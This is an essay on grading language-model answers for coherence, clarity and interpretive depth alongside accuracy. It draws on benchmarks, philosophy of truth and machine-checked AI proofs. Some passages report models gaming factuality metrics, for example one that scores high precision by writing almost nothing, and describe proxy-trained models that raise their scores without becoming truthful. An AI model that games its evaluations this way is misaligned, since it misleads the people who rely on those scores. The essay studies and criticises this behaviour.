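# Judging AI-generated answers by coherence, communicative efficacy and interpretive depth as well as by truth

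## What an accuracy score measures and what it leaves out

Developers and researchers who compare language models, which are computer programs that generate text in reply to text, usually grade them by accuracy. They ask a model a large set of questions and count how many of its answers match reference answers that they take to be correct. Readers often also want an answer whose parts fit together (coherence), that they can understand and act on (communicative efficacy), and that explains and interprets its subject well (interpretive depth). Teachers and editors have long judged human writing by qualities like these. We first need to know what an accuracy score counts before we can decide whether these qualities should also be used to judge a model's answers, and whether high marks on them are a reason to trust an answer.

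Take the question "Why did the First World War begin?" and three invented answers to it.

> Answer A. 28 June 1914: an assassin kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. 23 July: Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum. 28 July: Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. 30 July: Russia orders general mobilisation. 1 August: Germany declares war on Russia. 3 August: Germany declares war on France. 4 August: Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany.

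> Answer B. The war began because Russia attacked first. After the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia, and Russia, as Serbia's protector, sent its army across the Austro-Hungarian border in late July 1914. Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary, so it declared war on Russia. France was Russia's ally, so Germany had to fight France too. Britain joined the war when German troops marched into Belgium on their way to France.

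> Answer C. One reading places most of the responsibility on Berlin, which assured Vienna of its support on 5–6 July, before Vienna drafted an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to refuse. The rival reading spreads responsibility across the capitals, and its main evidence is that Russia ordered general mobilisation before Germany did. The first reading better explains why Vienna went ahead, but the rival better explains why a Balkan war became a general one.

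The dates in A are all correct, but A doesn't explain why one event led to the next. B is easy to read, but it describes a Russian invasion that never happened. Russia had mobilised but not attacked when Germany declared war on it. B's explanation fails without the invasion, because it depends on Germany coming to the aid of an ally under attack. C is accurate and weighs two readings of the evidence, but most people would have to read it three times to understand it.

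### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes an answer by computing a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, adding one to the text, and repeating the process. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions improve. In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) gave OpenAI's model InstructGPT an old syllogism that broke off at "Socrates is", and the model put a probability of 99.12% on "mortal". They also ran 100 queries of "Two plus two equals" on models from the same family. The larger models were more often wrong, in up to a quarter of cases, while answers to other simple sums varied much less. Munn and colleagues trace the errors to George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which the Party can decree that two and two make five. "Five" is therefore a reasonable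 prediction of how a familiar phrase continues, even though it is false as arithmetic, and training on prediction alone does not separate likely continuations from true ones.

Those models are long out of date, and current ones can search the web before they answer, but developers still add a second stage of training that InstructGPT made standard in 2022. OpenAI hired 40 English-speaking workers to pick the best of several sample answers to each prompt. It then trained the model further on their choices, with the stated aim of making it helpful, truthful and harmless. Munn and colleagues describe this as turning truth into something a production process can deliver, and they find four textbook theories of truth mixed together in that process. Training on internet text favours what many people have written (truth as consensus). Workers check answers against the world as they know it (correspondence)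 and against their other beliefs (coherence), and the instruction to prefer helpful answers adds usefulness as a criterion (pragmatism).

This is a persuasive description of how ratings come about, but it does not follow that OpenAI's workers made anything true. A rating records which answer a worker preferred, and preferring a false answer does not make it true. Munn and colleagues do not draw the stronger conclusion either. They want to keep the idea that people can test claims against some reality, however imperfectly they understand it.

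### Counting correct answers

The simplest form of grading is exact match, in which a program accepts the model's answer only if it is identical to the reference answer, also called the ground truth. This works for multiple-choice letters and whole numbers, but it fails on ordinary prose, where "Berlin" and "It's Berlin" are the same answer. Many test makers now use a second language model, called a model judge, to compare the answers instead.

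A widely copied set of instructions for the judge comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. The judge sees the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns one of three grades. In the short version that *Cortex* (2026) uses, an answer is correct if it gives the same information as the reference and adds nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it is wrong, incomplete or includes a false claim, and "not attempted" if it is a refusal, a statement that the model doesn't know, or too vague to assert anything. A fuller version, in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), gives examples of borderline cases. If the reference is 120k, the judge should accept 124k and 115k but reject 113k, and it should grade a wrong answer as incorrect even if the answer opens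 with "I think".

A tester can compute several scores from the same grades, and those scores can rank models differently. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual tests from Google, reports both plain accuracy (correct answers divided by all questions) and accuracy on attempted questions only. On its test of recall from memory, OpenAI's o3 had the higher plain accuracy, at 57.0% against 55.7% for GPT-5. But o3 declined to answer 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 answered 64.3% correctly and o3 58.2%. Overall, o3 gave about 41 wrong answers per hundred questions and GPT-5 about 31. Plain accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as a declined one, so a model that always guesses will tend to score higher.

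Newer models show the same split. On the AA-Omniscience test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest plain accuracy, 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 54 to 46 on the index that deducts points for wrong answers. Scores also depend on the instructions given to the model. In August 2026 the research group Epoch AI began telling models not to abstain and retired the scores it had measured without that instruction, according to the notes to its *SimpleQA Verified*.

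The choice of questions limits what accuracy can measure more than any of these scoring rules do. For the recall test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that ask for a single fact, have one unambiguous answer, and will have the same answer in years to come. Three human annotators then checked each question and answer, with instructions to mark an answer inaccurate if reliable sources disputed it. These rules are sensible for a test that a machine has to grade, but they exclude questions like "Why did the First World War begin?", which asks for more than one fact and which historians still argue about. A model could therefore answer every question on such a test correctly without explaining anything. OpenAI limited the test knowingly. Its *Introducing SimpleQA* presents the use of short questions as a narrowing of scope that makes factuality much easier to measure.

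### Counting claims in a longer text

For longer answers, researchers break the text into claims and check them one at a time. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines the unit, an "atomic" claim, as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information, and counts it as supported if some passage in an outside source, such as Wikipedia or a set of search results, supports it beyond debate. If an answer contains T claims and the sources support S of them, its precision is

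P = S / T.

Precision alone favours saying very little, so testers pair it with recall. The usual version fixes a number K of supported claims that a full answer ought to reach and sets

R = min(1, S / K).

Testers then combine precision (P) and recall (R) in their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), known as F1@K. An answer with 25 claims, 10 of them supported, and K set at 20 has a precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of about 0.44. This form of recall measures the quantity of supported claims. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a stricter form, in which the tester collects the facts that matter for the question and then checks how many of them the answer covers.

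Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, put this kind of scoring under pressure. They trained one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with five published methods for making models more factual, and scored the results with a standard claim checker. The model with the highest precision on biographies had got there by writing almost nothing: on average 0.4 supported claims per biography, against 12 for the untrained model. Among the models that wrote at length, roughly two answers in five contained claims that were true and beside the point, and each of these earned full credit. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. (Those drops are probably too large, since the filter also threw out many claims that human checkers thought relevant.)

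The checker also gave true claims the same mark as false ones when the search found no evidence for them. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points. In an audit of 300 claims, on those where two human annotators agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Amatya and colleagues conclude that such scores are "mere proxies" for factuality. That seems right, and a stronger model would not change it, because the problem is how the claims are counted.

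Claim-by-claim checking can score texts like the three answers about 1914, which short-answer tests cannot. But it gives every claim the same weight, so B's invented invasion lowers the score no more than a wrong date would, although B's whole explanation depends on the invasion. No encyclopedia passage could settle C's main contention, that one reading explains Vienna's decision better than another, so a checker would either mark it unsupported or leave it out of the count.

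### Truth, justification and knowledge

A claim is true when things are as it describes them, whether or not anyone has checked. Accuracy is a measurement made with a particular set of references and a particular judge, either of which can be mistaken. Justification concerns the grounds for a claim. A person can have good grounds for believing something false, or arrive at a truth by luck. Knowledge, on most accounts, requires more than truth, but philosophers disagree about what else it requires.

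Research on language models has often skipped these distinctions. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a common procedure in which researchers credit a model with knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Yet the same model may answer "Berlin" to one wording and "Hamburg" to another. The traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief also requires grounds, and even those may not be enough. In a well-known type of counterexample, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, John looks into a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden from his view. His belief is true, so an accuracy test would mark him correct. He also has a reason for it, but few people would say that he knows it.

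Fierro and colleagues set out five definitions of knowledge from the philosophical literature and applied several of them to a small model, Llama-3-8B, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the claim, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore did not know the claim under a demanding version of knowledge as true belief, which requires a believer's other beliefs to be consistent with the one in question. It met the justified-true-belief definition, because when asked to explain step by step it gave a sound account that treated egg-laying as an exception. It also passed a looser, pragmatic test, under which a belief counts as knowledge if it mostly leads to correct and relevant predictions. So whether the correct answer counted as knowledge depended on what else the researchers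 examined.

They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 49% rejected the definition of knowledge as true belief, while 52% of the computer scientists accepted it. The definition that did best across both groups was that knowledge is a belief reached through intellectual virtue, which roughly means aiming at the truth and reaching it for that reason; 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed with it. Only 11% of philosophers said that language models know things now, and 54% said they don't; among computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. A survey cannot settle what knowledge is, and this one left out the consistency requirement when it described knowledge as true belief, which may have put some philosophers off. Still, the definitions that both groups liked best depend on how a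 belief came about, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

### Working definitions of the three criteria

No established source seems to define coherence, communicative efficacy and interpretive depth together. *Beyond Factuality* (2023) comes fairly close, with a grading guide that covers factuality, relevance, coherence and other qualities. Liu (2026) studied the words of praise and blame in 553 journal articles about AI, and argues in *AI Virtue* that there is not yet a shared framework for judging the worth of knowledge made with AI. The definitions below are therefore working definitions.

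Coherence is a property of the text and its claims. Textual coherence is how well the sentences connect and read as one piece. Coherence of content is how far the claims, within one answer or across several, agree with and support one another. Answer B has plenty of both. Answer A has little textual coherence, and its claims are consistent but do little to support each other. The platypus answers are each fluent, but they lack coherence of content because they cannot all be true.

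Communicative efficacy is how far an answer leaves its intended readers understanding it, with well-founded confidence, and able to act on it. The same text can therefore succeed with a historian and fail with a schoolchild, as C probably would. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) separates criteria that an observer can judge from a conversation, including coherence and accuracy, from criteria that rest on the user's own impressions. Efficacy does not fit neatly into either group, because it depends on the reader but a reader's impression cannot establish it. Someone who comes away from B feeling well informed, for example, has confidence without good grounds. Efficacy also depends on the reader's purpose. The students in *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) asked whether an AI answer was "enough" for their assignment as well as whether it was correct.

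Interpretive depth is how much an answer explains about its subject and how well it supports its reading against rival readings. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) defines a related notion, interpretive quality, as the adequacy of a reading "under a stated horizon", that is, from a declared standpoint. A judge of depth therefore has to know the evidence and the competing readings, which makes depth the hardest of the three qualities to grade. C has some depth and A has almost none. B explains a good deal, but its account of how the war started is wrong.

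Each criterion could serve as a supplement to truth, a proxy for it or a substitute for it, and an argument for one of these roles need not support the others. As a supplement, the criterion counts in addition to truth, so C would lose marks for its prose even though everything in it is right. As a proxy, it is treated as a sign of truth when nobody can check the facts directly. A reader who trusted B because it is coherent would be using coherence in this way. As a substitute, it replaces truth, so B would lose no marks for its invented invasion.

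## The arguments for judging answers by more than correctness

If a free and infallible fact-checker marked every claim in every answer as true or false, people who use coherence, communicative efficacy and interpretive depth as a supplement to truth would still use them, because two answers with identical marks can differ in how clear they are and how much they explain. People who use these criteria as a proxy for truth would stop, because they only wanted to know what was true. People who use them as a substitute for truth would not need the fact-checker.

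The three claims also need different kinds of support. The proxy claim is about probability. It says that

P(true | high score) > P(true | low score),

and a tester can refute it by collecting answers and checking them. The supplement claim says that of two equally true answers, the one with the higher score is better. That is a judgment of value, so its defenders have to explain why readers should want the quality in question. The substitute claim says that a false answer loses nothing by being false.

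In *Beyond Accuracy*, the legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that developers should keep improving accuracy but add other safeguards. They object that regulators and AI companies treat accuracy as the main cure for false output. They warn of an "accuracy paradox", in which people trust a system more blindly, and so check it less, when it looks more accurate. The paradox is a conceptual argument rather than a measured effect. It gives no reason to care less about truth, since much of the harm it describes comes from people believing the claims that are still false.

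Five arguments for looking beyond accuracy come up often, and people tend to take them to prove more than they do.

### Most truths are not worth having

Some truths are not worth the trouble of finding. The philosopher Ernest Sosa gives the example of counting the grains in a handful of beach sand. People ask questions because they want something from the answer, and most truths would give them nothing they want, so the worth of an answer can't just be the number of truths in it. Philip Kitcher concludes in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that science aims at significant truths, where significance depends partly on what people need and are curious about.

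Claim-by-claim scoring gave the models that Amatya and colleagues tested full credit for claims that were true but irrelevant. *Beyond Factuality* found that relevance and coherence mattered more than small factual mistakes when another system had to use a model's text.

Testers would not need new criteria for questions that a list can answer. They could ask better questions and count only the relevant claims, and accuracy would then measure significant truth. This works less well for "Why did the First World War begin?", because there a fact's significance depends on its connection to other facts. Answers A and C both mention Russia's general mobilisation, but it is one of seven dates in A and the main evidence in C for spreading responsibility across the capitals. To see that difference, a grader has to judge how the claims bear on one another, which means judging coherence and depth.

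The argument therefore supports judging answers by other qualities in addition to correctness, but not instead of it, because it rests on the value of a kind of truth. If anything, the importance of the invented invasion makes B's error worse.

### Understanding and useful falsehoods

In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig describes a reader who learns from a book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America until the late nineteenth century. The reader can answer any question on the subject and sees how the causes fit together. But most of the available books are wrong, and the reader picked an accurate one by luck. On many accounts, such luck rules out knowledge. Kvanvig thinks the reader still understands, because understanding consists in grasping how pieces of information explain and support one another. A count of correct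 statements doesn't measure that grasp, since someone could memorise every sentence in the book without seeing how any of them connect.

Catherine Elgin goes further, in an article of 2004 and a book of 2017 that are both called *True Enough*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Understanding is one of the main things we want from inquiry.
2. Scientists get much of their understanding from idealisations, which are descriptions that they know to be false if taken literally.
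3. These falsehoods do some of the work, so an account without them would give less understanding.
4. An account can therefore be better for containing falsehoods, and a rule that grades it by its share of true sentences will sometimes grade it wrongly.

The standard example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). The model behind it treats molecules as points that take up no room and do not attract each other, which is not true of any real gas. Yet for nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the law is wrong by well under one per cent. At a thousand atmospheres, the real volume is roughly double the predicted one. Elgin calls such models felicitous falsehoods. This one shares a feature with real gases and makes that feature easier to see by leaving out the rest.

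Many philosophers reply that understanding still requires truth. Kvanvig himself tolerates errors only at the edges of a subject and insists that the central claims be true. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens interprets setting the size of the molecules to zero as a way of saying that their size makes no difference to the behaviour being explained, which is true at low pressure. On this reading, the model's false statements are a kind of shorthand for true ones, and what we understand through the model is true.

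The dispute matters less for grading answers than it first appears to. Elgin accepts a departure from the truth only if it is negligible for the purpose at hand. B's invented invasion is not negligible, so both camps would mark B down. Both would also pass a school textbook that calls molecules points, although a program that checks one sentence at a time might mark that sentence false. The argument therefore supports the supplement claim and a correction to how testers count accuracy. It does not excuse a falsehood just because readers find it illuminating. A reader who applied the gas law at a thousand atmospheres would get a badly wrong volume, however well they felt they understood it.

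### Questions with several legitimate answers

Some questions have several answers that competent judges would accept. A tester who put one historian's explanation of the First World War in the answer key, for example, would penalise a model for agreeing with other historians. Graders therefore seem to need a criterion other than accuracy for such questions, and some researchers look for one in hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation.

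This conclusion is hasty, because a question can attract several answers for different reasons. It may be ambiguous. "Why did the war begin?" could mean why Vienna attacked Serbia or why a Balkan quarrel became a European war, and the two readings in C may each be right about one of these. Or a question may have one true answer that nobody has established, such as what an Austrian minister privately expected on a given day in July. Or there may be no single truth to find, as with the best translation of a poem. Only in this last case is there no correct answer to judge by, and even then a translator can get a word wrong.

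A defender of accuracy can also change what the model has to get right. A grader can check the claim "Historians disagree, and these are the main readings." This seems to me the best objection, but Li and colleagues identify one of its limits. They describe a fault called "consensus illusion", in which an answer gives one perspective and leaves the reader thinking that everyone agrees. Every sentence in such an answer could be true, so the grader would need to know the competing readings and notice which are missing.

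This argument again supports using the criteria to supplement truth. A question with several legitimate answers still has illegitimate ones, including B. People may also be tempted to use the criteria as a proxy for truth when a true answer exists but nobody has found it.

### Missing and expensive reference answers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it said that the reinforcement stage of the training had no source of truth. Legg quotes this admission in *Peirce and Generative AI*, a draft chapter on what the nineteenth-century American philosopher can teach us about language models. The same difficulty faces anyone who has to judge answers before the facts are known, or who lacks the means to check them. A grader can see whether an answer is coherent and clear just by reading it, and if these qualities go together with truth, the grader can rely on them until somebody checks the facts.

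A computer can check every step of a proof, but this doesn't show that the statement proved is the one mathematicians have in mind. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof, written in the programming language Lean, of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The post argues that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof goes through.

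This uses coherence as a proxy, which is reasonable. If a mistake in a definition had removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof of it would pass the computer's check. But a mistake that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still pass, so the proxy would miss the error.

Proxies for ordinary answers have a similar weakness, and it is harder to locate. Testers have to validate a proxy on answers that somebody can check, then apply it to answers that nobody can, and the two groups may differ. Developers who train a model to score well on the proxy may also raise its scores without making its answers true more often. The argument from missing references therefore supports the proxy claim only where there is evidence that the proxy works. It does not support the substitute claim, because an answer can be true or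 false even when nobody can check it.

### Machines that do not aim at truth

The most provocative argument starts from how language models work. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, borrow their key term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care either way. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, summarises their view: developers design chatbots to produce convincing text, whether or not it is true, so "bullshit" describes the output better than "lies". Some people conclude that truth is the wrong yardstick for such text. The full argument would be:

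1. Language models produce text without aiming at truth.
2. We should judge a text by the standard that its producer aims at.
3. So we should not judge the text of language models by whether it is true.

Hicks and colleagues assert something like the first premise, but they don't draw the conclusion. Calling a text bullshit is a complaint that makes sense only if the text should have been produced with some care for the truth.

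In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) describe the transformer, the design behind most language models, as a "coherence engine" that extends patterns in text and fills in something plausible where its training data is thin. OpenAI had blamed false answers on tests that reward guessing, but Ackermann and Emanuilov think that changing the incentives cannot fix a fault in the design. They want to enforce truth more strictly, with an outside program that checks each proposed claim against a structured store of facts and blocks the answer if the claim fails. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* points out that truthfulness is only one of many measures that developers use, but its question about a legal duty makes sense only if truth is an appropriate standard.

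The argument fails at its second premise. A thermometer has no interest in the temperature, but we still judge it by whether its reading is correct. Leighton makes a similar point in *Do LLMs Speak?* about maps and written notes. They have no intentions, yet people draw inferences from them, act on them and assess them for correctness. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining", a passer-by can still read the note and take an umbrella. Likewise, "Russia attacked first" is false whether a historian or a model produces it. The origin of a sentence does not determine whether it is true, though it may affect how far we should trust the sentence before checking it.

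Ackermann and Emanuilov's first premise, that a transformer has no mechanism of its own for withholding an answer, also needs qualifying, because GPT-5 declined some of the questions on Google's recall test. They would presumably call this another learned pattern of words, and they may be right. But a reader needs to know whether the model declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and testers can measure that.

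Models now produce proofs that computers check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He made the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's main library. Dozens of people ran the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

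A defender of the argument could answer that the truth here comes from the checker and the model supplies only text. That is partly right, and it fits what Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend. But a checker can only accept or reject what the model writes, and it would not have had 17 million lines to accept if the model's output were unrelated to truth.

The part of the argument that holds up is a warning against using coherence as a proxy for truth. If developers build machines that make text coherent whether or not it is true, a coherent answer from one is weaker evidence of truth than a coherent account from a witness who finds it hard to invent a consistent false story.

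### What mathematicians want after the proof checks

For part of mathematics, Lean is close to an infallible fact-checker, so we can see what else people ask for when they have one. The largest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers over a sign error, none of which included Lean code.

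Lean code has to pass some tests before it certifies a paper. Xena reports that of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, and its code proves only a lesser corollary. Code can also misstate a result in subtle ways. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If a programmer writes "natural numbers" instead, Lean includes zero, and the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. These are problems of correctness that people can fix by checking, and the Riemann proof has passed all the tests.

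The clearest demand for more than correctness comes from Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing. In 2016 Yuen proved a theorem about how quickly the chance of winning falls when players have to win many copies of a quantum game at once. OpenAI's model has now proved a much stronger version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct, partly because there is a Lean version, but wants to know how it works and expects to need time to digest it. Yuen could already see that it starts where the 2016 paper left off and gets further with techniques that experts in neighbouring fields probably know. OpenAI's document on the model's reasoning was less helpful, and Yuen called it "interesting but opaque".

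A proof can be readable without being explanatory. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. One way to prove this is to check that the formula holds for n = 1, then show that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. This proof is short and easy to follow, but you need to know the formula before you start. Another way is to write the sum forwards and, underneath, backwards. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). Both proofs are correct and readable, but most people feel that the second shows where the formula comes from.

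Alpöge's proof is unreadable and not yet explanatory. It came without a paper. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge had decided it wouldn't be readable anyway.

Mathematicians have responded by asking for both correctness and understanding. Nine of them, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, set up a group called AGMAI to advise AI companies. They surveyed other mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) then recommended that AI labs formalise their proofs as far as possible and have a model write up each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction. If nobody understands a result yet, the group wants the lab to help fund efforts to understand it, because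 human understanding "remains of paramount importance".

This asks for more than OpenAI had offered in August. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its results, while the model had generated the arguments. By October the company had changed its position, and *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on understanding the major results.

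Experts in formal proof have also resisted the idea that checking is enough. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to putting all of mathematics into Lean but expect lasting damage if people do it badly and in a hurry. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October reached a compatible view, that formal proof "should supplement existing mathematical practice" (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

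A sceptic could suspect that mathematicians want readable proofs only so that they can check them, or that they are defending their jobs. Certification answers the first suspicion, because mathematicians still want readable proofs after the checking is done. The second is harder to dismiss. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that AI companies put technical validity above "accountability, clarity, accessibility, and understanding". It also attacks the power of those companies and says that no mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct. Certification has since made that last point out of date, but not the complaint about understanding.

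In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford complains that many public statements confuse worries about jobs with the aims of research. Juhász says the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether people or machines make the discoveries. Because Juhász welcomes the machines, this is better evidence that understanding matters than the same view from someone who wants to keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

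De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want the definition of a proof to require understanding. For most of history, they argue, mathematicians could grasp and share a proof, and each reader gained a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Losing this is a real loss, because although anyone with a big enough computer can rerun Alpöge's code, they then rely on the software and not on their own grasp of the argument. Still, redefining the word seems a mistake. The Riemann hypothesis is true whatever we call the 17 million lines, and it is useful to be able to say that a proof is certain even though we have learned nothing from it yet.

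How to supply the missing understanding is partly an empirical question. Stan Letovsky, who studied transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar code, hopes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that lessons about what makes software comprehensible will carry over to proofs. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a reason to want that understanding, a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." With "by themselves", Thurston is asking for more than theorems, and he doesn't suggest that a clear and satisfying argument for a false theorem would be enough.

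### Truth as the end of inquiry

None of the five arguments supports the substitute claim. Defending it probably requires a different account of truth, and the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel proposed one in 2024. As Legg describes their paper, they argued that no authority vouches for ChatGPT's writing and that we should stop looking for one. In their view, texts create their own meaning and value, and people negotiate the standards of truth among themselves. If so, it is hard to say what an answer could lack if its readers accept it.

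Legg thinks they missed an alternative from Charles Peirce, one of the founders of pragmatism. Pragmatists explain ideas by their practical consequences. For Peirce, a true belief is roughly one that inquiry would settle on if people kept testing it without limit, which is a much stricter standard than the crude pragmatist view that whatever works is true. The community of inquirers has no fixed boundary and includes people not yet born, so no present reader or majority can decide what is true. No test can certify a belief for good, but all inquirers are aiming at the same thing.

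Legg illustrates this with an imaginary pink beetle. Someone finds, names and describes it. Other people look for more specimens, correct the description and work out how the species fits with the rest of biology. The name and the knowledge attached to it get their meaning from this process. A language model has learned the associations between words in great detail, but in Legg's view it lacks the link to particular beetles that would force it to correct itself.

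This account gives coherence, communication and interpretation a larger role than simply matching sentences to facts would. Inquirers need to understand each other, compare readings and see how their findings fit together. Peirce compared good reasoning to a cable, which can be strong even if each fibre is slender, as long as there are enough fibres and they are closely connected. But the fibres are ways of getting at the truth, which they supplement or perhaps indicate rather than replace.

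Peirce's theory has a well-known difficulty with lost facts. Either it rained on a particular field one morning ten thousand years ago or it didn't, and perhaps no amount of inquiry could find out. Legg's case against language models is also dated. One of its examples is an early version of ChatGPT that wrote that Romeo commits suicide but then could not answer whether he dies in the play. Legg's dismissal of generated texts as worthless does not fit the machine-checked proofs. The account of truth doesn't depend on either point.

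By 2025 Coeckelbergh was warning that language models could encourage relativism, the belief that every group has its own truth, and also the more extreme attitude that truth doesn't matter at all. The concern is political, because several theories of democracy expect citizens to debate from mostly true beliefs and to change their minds when someone shows that they are wrong. If truth is only a matter of rhetoric, nobody can show anyone that they are wrong, and the most skilful demagogue wins. Coeckelbergh draws on Hannah Arendt, who thought that totalitarian rule depends on people for whom the difference between fact and fiction no longer exists.

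This is a serious argument against grading models as if the substitute claim were true. Developers who rewarded coherent, clear and satisfying answers, with no penalty for false ones, would be training models to do what Coeckelbergh fears. But an argument from consequences can't show that relativism is false, and this one doesn't apply to every theory of democracy. Joseph Schumpeter, for example, asked citizens to do little more than choose between competing elites. Coeckelbergh also gives an overview of risks without evidence of how often they occur.

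The warning is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper. Coeckelbergh could say that people may negotiate a standard that includes respect for shared facts. But when two groups disagree about the facts, they need something to appeal to besides their own agreement, and Peirce's account provides it.

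## What coherence means and how it is measured

Coherence has at least four meanings, so testers have to decide which one to measure before using it as a supplement to truth or a proxy for it. The first is textual coherence, which means the prose is connected. The other three concern content. The second is logical consistency, which means the claims could all be true together. The third is mutual support, which means the truth of some claims makes the others more likely. The fourth is agreement across answers, which means the model gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question.

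An output can have any one of these without the other three. Suppose exactly one of six equally likely suspects robbed a bank, and someone asks a model about the robbery more than once. Here are four invented results.

Suppose a model is asked who robbed a bank and answers, "John spent the whole evening at home, so he cannot have robbed the bank. When he left the bank with the money, he therefore drove straight to his sister's house." This answer is incoherent because its second sentence contradicts its first. If the model blames Mary the next time it is asked, its answers are also inconsistent with each other.

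For example, a model writes, "Banks close at five. Mary owns a bicycle. It rained on Tuesday." These sentences are consistent with one another but otherwise unconnected. The next time, the model writes that Mary has never owned a bicycle.

> Mutual support only. "Either John or James. Either James or Mary. Either John or Mary." The next time, the model clears all three.

> Agreement only. "Tuesday guilty John. John not guilty." The model repeats this word for word every time.

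In the example of mutual support, each claim has a probability of one in three, and learning that one is true raises the probability of each of the others to one in two. But the claims can't all be true, because whoever the robber is, at least one claim rules that person out. If we look for support across the whole set and not just between pairs, this set has none.

### Scoring connected prose

Before language models could grade text, researchers built discourse-coherence models, programs that score how well sentences follow on from each other. A well-known one is the entity grid of Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata (2008). It makes a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing. Each cell records whether that person or thing is the sentence's subject, its object, in some other position or absent. In answer B, the account of 1914 with the invented invasion, the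 column for Russia reads: subject, subject, other, other, absent. The program then counts each kind of transition between sentences, such as subject to other, and learns which are typical of good prose by comparing real texts with copies whose sentences are shuffled.

The grid does not depend on what the sentences mean. If we changed B to read that Russia "did not send its army" across the border, B would contradict its own first sentence, but the grid would stay the same.

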